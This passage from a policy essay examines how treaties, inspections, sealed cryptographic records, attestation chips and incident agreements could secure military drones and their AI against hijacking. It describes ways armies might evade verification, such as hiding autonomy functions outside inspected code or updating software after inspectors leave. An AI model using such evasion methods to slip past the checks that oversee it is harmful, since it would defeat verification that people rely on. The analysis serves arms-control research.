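The way car regulations are enforced is harder to copy. A carmaker needs foreign governments' permission to sell in their countries, but an army doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own drones. A government that lets an independent laboratory examine a family car's software may also refuse to let it examine a missile's. The method might work better for arms exports, if enough countries agreed to buy only from certified manufacturers. Even then, a manufacturer that sells mainly to a large army could ignore the requirement.

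### What a treaty would leave undone

A treaty would not make hackers comply. Treaties can impose duties on some groups other than states. For example, *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that the protocol's rules on mines apply to all parties to a conflict. But a criminal gang that hijacks a drone in peacetime is already breaking the law, and another rule is unlikely to deter it.

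A treaty also wouldn't bind states that don't join. Computer Weekly expects the major military powers to stay out, because they see great strategic value in autonomous weapons and some of the risks are still hypothetical. It points out that China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines.

This objection is stronger against a ban than against security standards. A state that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that keeps it, but a state that secures its drones makes them harder for anyone to hack, including states outside the treaty. The extra security could therefore be worth having even if a rival refused to join. It would still cost money and take time, and the rival could use that time to get ahead.

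Under a treaty, engineers would still have to find each software flaw, write a fix and install it, and ratifying wouldn't give a country more engineers if it had too few. Richer members could help by paying for training or shared test laboratories. Badly written rules could even make security worse if engineers spent their time documenting compliance instead of looking for flaws. Some ministries might also treat the treaty's minimum requirements as all they needed to do.

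Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international standards for testing military AI, but they worry that fixed ones would soon be out of date. They recommend a standing forum of governments that would revise the standards as new failures were discovered, "not a static treaty". Each government would test its own weapons with its own personnel, so it could follow the standards without disclosing sensitive details. Membership would be voluntary.

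A binding treaty could use a similar arrangement. The main text would contain lasting duties, such as testing weapons and repairing serious flaws, and a technical body would update the details. But governments don't like to accept rules that other states may later change. If each government kept the right to reject updates, the standards would soon differ between armies.

### What rivals have in common

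Rivals generally don't want each other's weapons to be secure. In a war, each would like to ground the other's drones with a hack, which might also kill fewer people than bombing the airfield. Governments sometimes leave flaws unrepaired to keep such attacks possible. The US National Security Agency reportedly used the flaw behind its hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which it did only after the tool had been stolen.

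An army can secure its own weapons without a treaty, but a treaty would also make its rival's weapons more secure. The army should welcome that only if it fears a third party hijacking those weapons more than it values its own chance to hack them. Countries that don't expect to hack anyone's weapons don't face this tradeoff, so they may be the most willing to accept strict standards.

Rivals have a common interest in avoiding false blame. If a third country hijacks one army's drone and destroys a neighbour's border post with it, both the army and the neighbour would benefit from proof that the army didn't order the attack. Records that nobody can alter undetected would help provide that proof. Limits on how far and how long a drone can operate would also help both sides, because they would restrict what a hijacker could do but wouldn't make the drone any harder for a rival to jam or disable.

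Rivals are less likely to agree on better encryption and repairing flaws, because these measures keep out foreign intelligence services as well as criminal gangs. Even the records could be controversial, since an army that can use them to prove its innocence after one attack may have to explain why it won't release them after another.

### Can arms control work for weapons that states need?

Bogosian doubts that a treaty could add much. He describes the research on arms control as mixed and says it seems to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security. If states build autonomous weapons because they fear each other's, he argues, activism is unlikely to stop them. He also worries that one-sided campaigns against these weapons mainly influence Western democracies and could leave them weaker than Russia or China. He advises people who still oppose the weapons to work for an international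 treaty instead.

Recent history gives him some support. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty on anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. But the rule has exceptions. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Both had considered these weapons important, although each kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

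In 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, replied to sceptics that a treaty doesn't have to cover every weapon. Negotiators could begin by banning well-defined types that are likely to be abused but give major powers little advantage, such as small drones that hunt people. They could exempt missile defences and agree on rules about human control, tracking and the spread of other weapons. The institute cited the treaties on biological weapons and blinding lasers as examples of bans on particular types.

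Some sceptics expect determined people to build the weapons despite a treaty. The institute answered that amateurs, or even armies working in secret, would be much less dangerous than major powers racing openly. It also rejected the argument that a country giving up autonomous weapons will lose to one that keeps them, reasoning that a treaty would bind both. That reasoning holds only if both countries join and comply.

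The institute largely accepts Bogosian's rule, and its proposal starts with weapons that states can do without. Its choice of small drones looks less convincing than it did in 2020, because these drones, most of them remotely piloted, have since caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine. An army that depends on them may not want to give up the autonomous versions, particularly when jamming makes the piloted ones unreliable.

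Security standards partly avoid this problem because armies could keep their weapons and might find them more dependable. An army that considers its drones vital could accept a duty to test them in peacetime, but it would be much less likely to accept a rule that delayed new drones during a war or made it tell other states about a flaw before repairing it.

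## Could compliance with a treaty be verified?

An army that agreed to test its drones fully, or to keep a person in charge of every attack, would want to know whether its rival was doing the same. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, because silos take a long time to build and stay in place. Drones are harder to check, because one that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's order.

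### Why software is harder to check than missiles

The two may even be the same drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition can switch between attacking on a person's authority and attacking on its own, depending on the mission. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) made a similar point in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. If a weapon can already find and track targets, they wrote, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". An inspector would have to show that the code contains no such switch, which they call "virtually impossible". The owner could also delete the switch before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

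Security is even harder to inspect. No test can show that a drone is free of flaws, so an inspector can only check whether the army took certain steps, such as testing the drone and fixing the flaws that the testers found.

Inspectors can check some features of an autonomous weapon without reading its code. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest regulating physical characteristics such as size, weight and payload. Rules of this kind could limit the damage from a hack. For example, a hijacker can't send a drone to a city 50 kilometres away if its battery lasts for only 20 kilometres, and an inspector can measure the battery. The owner could still fit a bigger one once a war began.

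Gubrud and Altmann also expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need large test programmes, which are difficult to hide. That argument is less convincing now than in 2013, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulation, and a test flight in which software takes over for the last kilometre may look like any other drone flight.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

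Rivals could often save money by agreeing not to have an arms race, but each may fear that the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much.

In one model of arms control, one state might secretly arm while another watches. A deal can work only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

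Suppose that a state will cheat unless its chance of getting caught is at least 40 percent, but any inspection with more than a 25 percent chance of catching it would reveal too much. Then no inspection satisfies both states, and they arm even though both would prefer a deal. If inspectors could detect cheating equally well while learning less, the limit might rise from 25 to 50 percent, and an inspection with a 40 to 50 percent chance of catching a cheater would satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off between detection and secrecy, a deal is always possible in their model, however great the temptation to cheat. Reducing what inspections reveal may therefore help more than improving detection.

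States can verify a treaty without inspectors if their own spies and satellites are good enough. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". An army with badly secured drones would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

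Refusing an inspection doesn't prove that a state is hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

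The two superpowers solved the problem once, in the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory, and the final treaty used narrower ones. To monitor a missile factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

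Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets is probably sharper still for the security of autonomous weapons. An inspector who counts missiles learns something that helps an enemy plan an attack, but the missiles still work. An inspector who reads a drone's code may find a flaw that disables every drone of that type, and can keep it secret. With a copy of the drone's recognition model, the inspector's government could practise fooling it with decoys. Sharing security records is also dangerous, because a red team's report lists the flaws it found and a repair log shows which remain.

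Monitoring data can also reveal more later than when it was collected. In *Proving the Negative*, a paper on agreements about training large AI models, Daley (2026) warns that AI tools will help states detect cheating but also draw other conclusions from the same data. For drones, even a seemingly harmless list of update dates could show a rival how long the army usually takes to repair a flaw. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what data they collected, kept and disclosed.

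### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme avoids reading the code. As Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains, a state would not have to prove that its weapons could never act alone. It would have to show that a person was in control each time it used force. The scheme has five steps:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack from a console. The console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
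2. A tamper-proof device computes a fingerprint of this record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The state keeps the record. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and stores the fingerprint that the console sends.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes work.
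5. If someone questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes its fingerprint again and compares the two.

The time stamps matter too. If the weapon fired before anyone gave the order, the order can't have caused the attack.

Cryptographers call this fingerprint a hash. A computer turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in one common method. Changing one pixel of the video produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. A match shows that the record hasn't changed since the box took its fingerprint, so the army can't rewrite it without being detected after hearing that the drones killed civilians.

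A match doesn't prove that the record was true to begin with. If an operator approves whatever the software suggests without looking, the record will still show hands on the controls and valid codes. An attack by an unregistered drone produces no record. The army could also refuse to open a record or claim that the enemy had destroyed it.

Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the fingerprints would get only "strings of gibberish". This is right for video, but a thief could work out the contents of a short file by guessing. If a target list names four of 100 known types of vehicle, there are about 3.9 million possible lists, and a laptop can compute all their fingerprints in seconds to find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to the file before taking its fingerprint prevents this.

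The scheme was designed for a treaty that banned most autonomous weapons, under which a person would order nearly every attack. If a treaty still let drones choose targets, the army could instead deposit a fingerprint of the software and the approved target list before each launch. Suppose a drone then hit a truck, and investigators found trucks on the list in its wreckage but not on the list that matched the deposited fingerprint. They would know that someone had changed the list after officers approved it. But if someone had added the trucks before approval, the two lists would match, and investigators would need earlier drafts to find the tampering.

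Gubrud and Altmann called the scheme a "conceptual sketch", and no treaty uses it. The cryptography is ordinary, and the idea of sealed declarations is old. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) reports that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar in 1990 for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. The boxes are harder, because they would have to be cheap enough for thousands of small drones, many of which explode on impact and would destroy the box.

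### Chips that report what a drone is running

Remote attestation might let an inspector check what software a drone is running now. A protected chip in the drone takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves it. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer. The inspector learns whether the drone is running the version that the army declared, without seeing the code.

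An inspector who confirms that a drone is still running its declared software learns only that the program hasn't changed. The inspector can't know what the program does unless somebody trustworthy has examined it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that could enforce rules as well as verify compliance, for example by keeping a drone from attacking without a person's approval. They designed the chips mainly for data centres and call the extension to military systems "still quite speculative". If the chips only verified compliance, a state could stop cooperating at any moment, but its rival could then do the same, and that risk might keep both in the agreement. If the chips enforced rules, an army might replace them with unrestricted chips when a war began. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*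 (2025), the first part of the same series, calls preventing this "a very difficult problem".

An army that wanted to cheat would also have the chip in its own workshop for years. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret attestation keys from Intel server processors. An owner who has such a key can forge the chip's attestations. A chip built for a treaty should be harder to attack, but its attackers would have much more money.

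An army that intends to comply might not want the chip either, because anyone who learned to control it could stop the army's drones from attacking. Pakistan suspected that American locks for its warheads could be used as kill switches in the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if their outputs differed. That may be acceptable in a data centre, but few commanders would accept a drone that locks during a battle because one processor is faulty.

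### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can check a random sample of drones instead of the whole fleet. Suppose 5 percent of a large fleet carries undeclared software. Each drone chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that 45 of them are all clean is 0.95^45, or about 10 percent. That gives inspectors about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one drone with undeclared software.

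| Share of fleet altered | Chance that 45 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 22 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 36% | 230 |

These figures are nearly the same for any large fleet. For the army with ten altered drones out of two hundred, the chance of detection is slightly higher, about 93 percent, because the inspectors don't check the same drone twice. Even a 36 percent chance could deter some cheats. In the earlier example of two racing armies, 12.5 percent was enough to deter an army that cared a lot about future generations of drones.

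The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the drones themselves, that the army hasn't left any off the list, and that an inspector can recognise undeclared software. Inspectors could recognise it by comparing software fingerprints if the army couldn't make the drone report a false one.

The result also goes out of date quickly. If the army updates all its drones the day after the inspectors leave, the 90 percent figure is no longer evidence of what the drones are running. Surprise visits would make such an update riskier, and attestation could nearly solve this problem in peacetime. But a patient cheat would keep every drone free of the forbidden update and store it on a server until a war began and the inspectors went home.

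### Inspectors from a neutral body

Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off, because it could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep their secrets. An inspectorate that stored the code for twenty countries' drones would attract highly skilled hackers. It would be safer for the inspectors to work in the army's own building and take away only fingerprints of the code.

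Inspectors could also examine only part of a system's software. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, proposes "verification zone" inspections, in which a third party checks that part to see whether any AI could control a regulated function, such as releasing a drone's weapon. Inspectors could later compare fingerprints of the code to see whether it had changed. They could also attach a device that measures the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, since unusual readings might reveal tampering. A cheat would try to hide the forbidden function outside the zone, so the inspection's reliability depends heavily on where inspectors draw the boundary.

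Inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons already exist, but one for software would be harder to staff. According to a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, inspectors at the existing bodies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. Its procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI changes substantially every six to 24 months.

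### Checking the work instead of the code

Inspectors could check how an army buys and tests its weapons without examining the software. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that procurement is when armies specify how people will control a weapon, carry out legal reviews and seek assurance that the weapon works. An auditor from a treaty body could ask whether and when a red team had attacked the drones, how many serious flaws it found and how long the repairs took, without needing to know what the flaws were.

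An army could cheat by hiring a weak red team, keeping it away from the worst parts of the system, or inventing a report later. Fingerprints could prevent invented reports. The army would deposit one for each report on the day the testers finished it. Years later, after the army had repaired the flaws or scrapped the drones, the auditors would pick a few reports at random for it to open. Opening old reports carries some risk, since manufacturers reuse old code in new weapons. The number of flaws is sensitive too, because a rival that learns of forty unrepaired flaws has reason to look for one.

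Checks on security procedures are the closest to being ready. Governments already inspect carmakers' procedures, and American auditors examine the Pentagon's. But those inspectors can withhold a certificate or report to a legislature that controls the budget, and a treaty body would have no such power over a major army. The checks also measure effort rather than how secure the weapons are, so an army could pass every one and still have drones that a good hacker could take over.

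### The 2026 research agenda

Two researchers at a US government laboratory think the technical tools for verification don't exist yet. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), compares AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

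Fujimoto and Benz want research on joint verification by several states, to replace the current practice of each state verifying itself. States would agree which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as its code, training data, logs or model weights. They would also use tamper-resistant equipment to monitor the computing power that goes into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose experiments to test this.

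Parts of this agenda are poorly suited to hacked weapons. Sharing a target recogniser's weights would give a rival what it needs to design decoys. Monitoring computing power might reveal a huge military training project, but it could miss a drone's recogniser, which can be small, and it wouldn't reveal a poisoned model, which takes no more computing power to train than a clean one. Logs look more promising, because a state could keep them sealed until somebody questioned an attack.

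### Does a treaty need verification?

No method catches all cheating, so governments must decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley cites the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

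*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight of any kind. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Another analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that more dangerous weapons only sometimes get stricter verification.

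Some unverified treaties have worked well. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on blinding lasers, expanding bullets and weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. Lamberth and Scharre add that the treaties on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require states to report on destroying their stocks but don't require formal inspections. In their view, states comply mainly because they fear an enemy will answer a violation in kind, and a treaty's legal status makes little difference. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

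The Biological Weapons Convention has a much worse record. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's role only in 1992. Inspectors might have struggled even with full access, because much of the equipment has civilian uses. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The example comes from the work of Vaynman and Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies how civilian uses affect arms control.

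The convention's members are still debating how to fix this. A working group ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At a later session, delegates agreed on most of a text about what talks on verification might cover (CBW Events, 2026). The group's next session begins on 7 December 2026.

Inspectors don't guarantee compliance either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but nobody has used this power, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the convention's inspectorate later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

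A rule requiring human control of attacks would probably resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the ban on blinding lasers. Few armies have much use for a laser that blinds people, and its victims are evidence of a violation. Armies would have more reason to break a rule on human control, because a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its link is very useful, and its victims can't tell whether a person chose them. Without something like sealed records, an army would have good reason to suspect that its rival was cheating.

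Security standards are different because an army that secretly ignores them makes its own drones easier to hack. The temptation to cheat is weaker, at least outside a war or a close race, so occasional audits might be enough. But the fear of retaliation, which Lamberth and Scharre consider so important, wouldn't do much to deter cheating, because an army usually can't see that its rival has skipped a test and would gain little by leaving its own drones insecure in response.

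## Can states cooperate on this risk without a treaty?

Governments can cooperate without a treaty on autonomous weapons. They can make public promises, set up a direct line to a rival's headquarters, or refuse to sell drones to a careless buyer. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for steps that make states less likely to misread each other. Most are voluntary. Two of the best-known, from the Cold War, were legally binding, but they covered only a few kinds of incident and bound only two governments.

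### Promises about military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It lists ten measures that governments "should" carry out. Two apply directly to hacked weapons. Governments should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, and they should be able to respond to "unintended behavior", for example by deactivating the system.

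The declaration goes further than the CCW's 2019 principle on hacking, which covers only the development and purchase of weapons. An army that followed it would keep testing its drones after they entered service. But each government decides for itself what counts as rigorous, and only its own defence staff need to be able to audit the work. An off switch helps only if someone notices that the drone is misbehaving and the intruder hasn't disabled the switch.

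According to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. The list of endorsers described late that year in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* did not include China or Russia. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz puts the total at 60 and thinks the declaration has started to create shared norms.

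But American support for this kind of text has weakened. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal talks on military AI. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The vote didn't cancel the declaration, but the declaration is less reassuring when the government that proposed it opposes even informal talks on military AI.

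The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for their closing documents has fallen:

| Summit | States endorsing the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 | No | No |

These figures come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), which counted endorsements three weeks after the last summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states present had signed on the day. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The document has 20 principles, covering robust testing, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with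 national security". An adviser from the UN's disarmament research institute told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, so the drop in support doesn't only reflect views on AI.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. If he is using the term strictly, a voluntary promise won't stop a race, since each side gains by breaking it whatever the other does. In an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if the other also shows it, a promise can help if the rival believes it. The summits gave rivals little reason to believe such promises, since nobody checks compliance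 and the 2026 document did not include the permanent forum for dialogue that an expert commission had recommended.

### Two agreements from the Cold War

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a two-page agreement to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) required them to notify each other immediately if an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Both sides also had to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if that interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages were to go over the hotline between the two governments.

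The agreement also required each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". Two rivals therefore accepted a binding duty to secure their weapons, but each alone judged whether it was doing enough. The agreement would not cover a hijacked drone with a conventional warhead.

The incidents-at-sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed each other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it banned simulated attacks and shining searchlights at the other side's bridge, and it required standard signals. It set no minimum distances between ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, naval attachés passed on complaints, and the navies met every year to review what had happened. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral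 military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* shows that twelve NATO members eventually had similar agreements with Moscow.

The annual meeting was useful in 1980. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times that April around one American ship, the *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to complain and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went, but declined the usual lavish hospitality. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the United States raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". He added that the US Navy had also changed how it intercepted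 Soviet bombers.

Lehman was defending an arrangement that his own navy ran, but he could cite changes on both sides. The rules didn't always work. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

### Rules for encounters with drones

Older agreements on military encounters do not cover drones well. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The definitions in a 2014 US–China memorandum on safe encounters also seem to leave out uncrewed craft, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, which describes an expert workshop on the problem.

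*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Horowitz and Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would tell each other about autonomous systems in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. They might also keep such weapons out of some places, mark them to show how autonomous they are, or declare that the weapons will never fire first. The agreement could be binding but wouldn't have to be. Its main attraction is that it would regulate a drone's behavior, which a rival can observe without reading the drone's code.

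A follow-up report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), proposes adding a way for a craft to signal that its owner has lost control of it. It also suggests a promise not to blind the other side's drones or disrupt their control links, which would rule out some jamming in peacetime. The United States could announce some rules alone, then negotiate modest ones with China and more ambitious ones later. Either side could suspend nearly all of these rules at any time.

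A loss-of-control signal would work well when a drone loses its link, but a hijacker would try to switch the signal off, or might trigger it falsely to make the owner look incompetent. After a hijacking, the victim most wants to know which state is operating the drone and whether a person is controlling it, but the 2024 report warns that outsiders can't readily verify either.

### After a hijacking

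Suppose the army with two hundred drones has such an agreement with its neighbour. An operator sees one drone heading for the border and can't recall it. Four minutes later, a duty officer calls the neighbour's headquarters, reports the drone's type, position and course, says that nobody ordered the flight, and invites the neighbour to shoot it down. The neighbour tries but fails, and the drone destroys a border post. The army then offers its flight records, proposes a joint investigation and grounds the rest of the fleet.

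Cooperation without a treaty requires a communication line that somebody answers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, whose staff contacted each other every two hours to test their line and could send messages unrelated to any treaty. The 2024 CNAS report argues that China has tended to treat military links as a reward for better American behaviour. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

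If the army merely denies ordering the attack, the neighbour learns very little. Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that the army ordered it. Even if a guilty army would deny it only nine times in ten, and an innocent one always would, a denial lowers that probability to just 57 percent.

An accurate warning before the attack is much more convincing, because it could make a real attack fail. Suppose an innocent army would notice the hijacking and warn in time in 50 percent of cases, and a guilty one would give such a warning in only 5 percent. A warning then cuts the probability of guilt to 13 percent. But if no warning comes, the probability rises to 74 percent, even though the army may be innocent and not have noticed that its drone was hijacked.

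The neighbour also has specific reasons to doubt the army. The army could honestly warn about one drone, and sacrifice it, to distract attention from others. Its records can't prove that nobody gave a secret order. They will also make the army look guilty if the hacker altered the target list before officers approved it. The army may hold back its best evidence, because explaining how the hacker got in would teach the neighbour to do the same.

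An explanation can be partly true and still not be believed, as happened with the balloon. China said it was a civilian airship that wind had blown off course. American officials were convinced it was a spy balloon, so they had little reason to believe the claim about the wind. Months later General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, suggested that high winds had blown it off course.

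Grounding the fleet would be a convincing sign of good faith because the army would lose the use of its drones. That loss might also give a third country a reason to hijack one drone, in order to get the other 199 grounded. The army could instead offer to keep its drones away from the border, which the neighbour could check by radar.

Horowitz expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime, and he notes that it is hard to show that software acted by accident. The workshop that Founders Pledge describes tested the idea by giving groups of experts different rules in an imaginary 2030 crisis in the South China Sea. War on the Rocks reports that such exercises suggest the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis. Part of the reason is that leaders may find drones useful for showing resolve without risking lives. If both sides regularly use drones to send signals, each will probably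 mistake a hijacked drone for a deliberate signal from the other.

An incidents agreement therefore addresses the risk that states will wrongly blame each other. It wouldn't make the drones harder to hack unless the parties also copied the 1971 security duty and specified what it requires.

### Allies and customers

Allies can do more about security itself, because they already share networks and some secrets. In 2021, NATO adopted principles for military AI that call for testing each system's security throughout the system's life. A member can also keep a careless ally off its network until the ally meets a technical standard.

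Excluding an ally doesn't always change its behaviour. In 2019 the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme because Türkiye had bought a Russian air-defence system that might have helped Russia study the aircraft. Türkiye kept the Russian system. The removal protected the F-35's secrets but left NATO with a less capable member.

Countries that buy the same drone could share the cost of examining it. If a red team costs $5 million, a country with forty drones pays $125,000 per drone. Ten such countries splitting the cost would pay $12,500 per drone, and together they could press the manufacturer harder for its source code.

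States that sell weapons can also influence how buyers protect them. Under American law, a foreign government that buys American weapons must agree to protect them about as well as the United States would, and American officials monitor some of the most sensitive items. To reduce the risk of hacking, a seller could also require buyers to install updates promptly and report suspected intrusions. But such conditions are difficult to enforce in wartime. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion worth of closely monitored weapons sent to Ukraine. Nobody had confirmed on time where these weapons were, though they weren't necessarily missing.

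Competition between sellers also weakens export rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, discourages sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China, which isn't a member, sold armed drones to countries in the Middle East that the United States had turned down. In 2020 the United States decided to apply the strictest rule only to faster drones, which let its manufacturers compete.

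### The UN's norms for cyberspace

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. The norms were not written for weapons, but several are relevant to them. Under these norms, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain and try to prevent the spread of harmful hidden functions, which would include a backdoor in a drone's chip. They should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and should share remedies. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to identify the attacker. Since 2024 governments have also had a UN directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents.

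These norms address gaps that incident agreements leave open, particularly flaws in purchased software, but their record is discouraging. In June 2017, less than two years after the norms were agreed, hackers sent destructive software to Ukrainian companies through an update to an accounting program. The software spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Britain and the United States blamed Russia's armed forces, but Russia denied responsibility. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the major powers don't clearly share an interest in restraint in cyberspace, and that some states want to avoid limits on what they do there.

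### Should a government tell a rival about a flaw?

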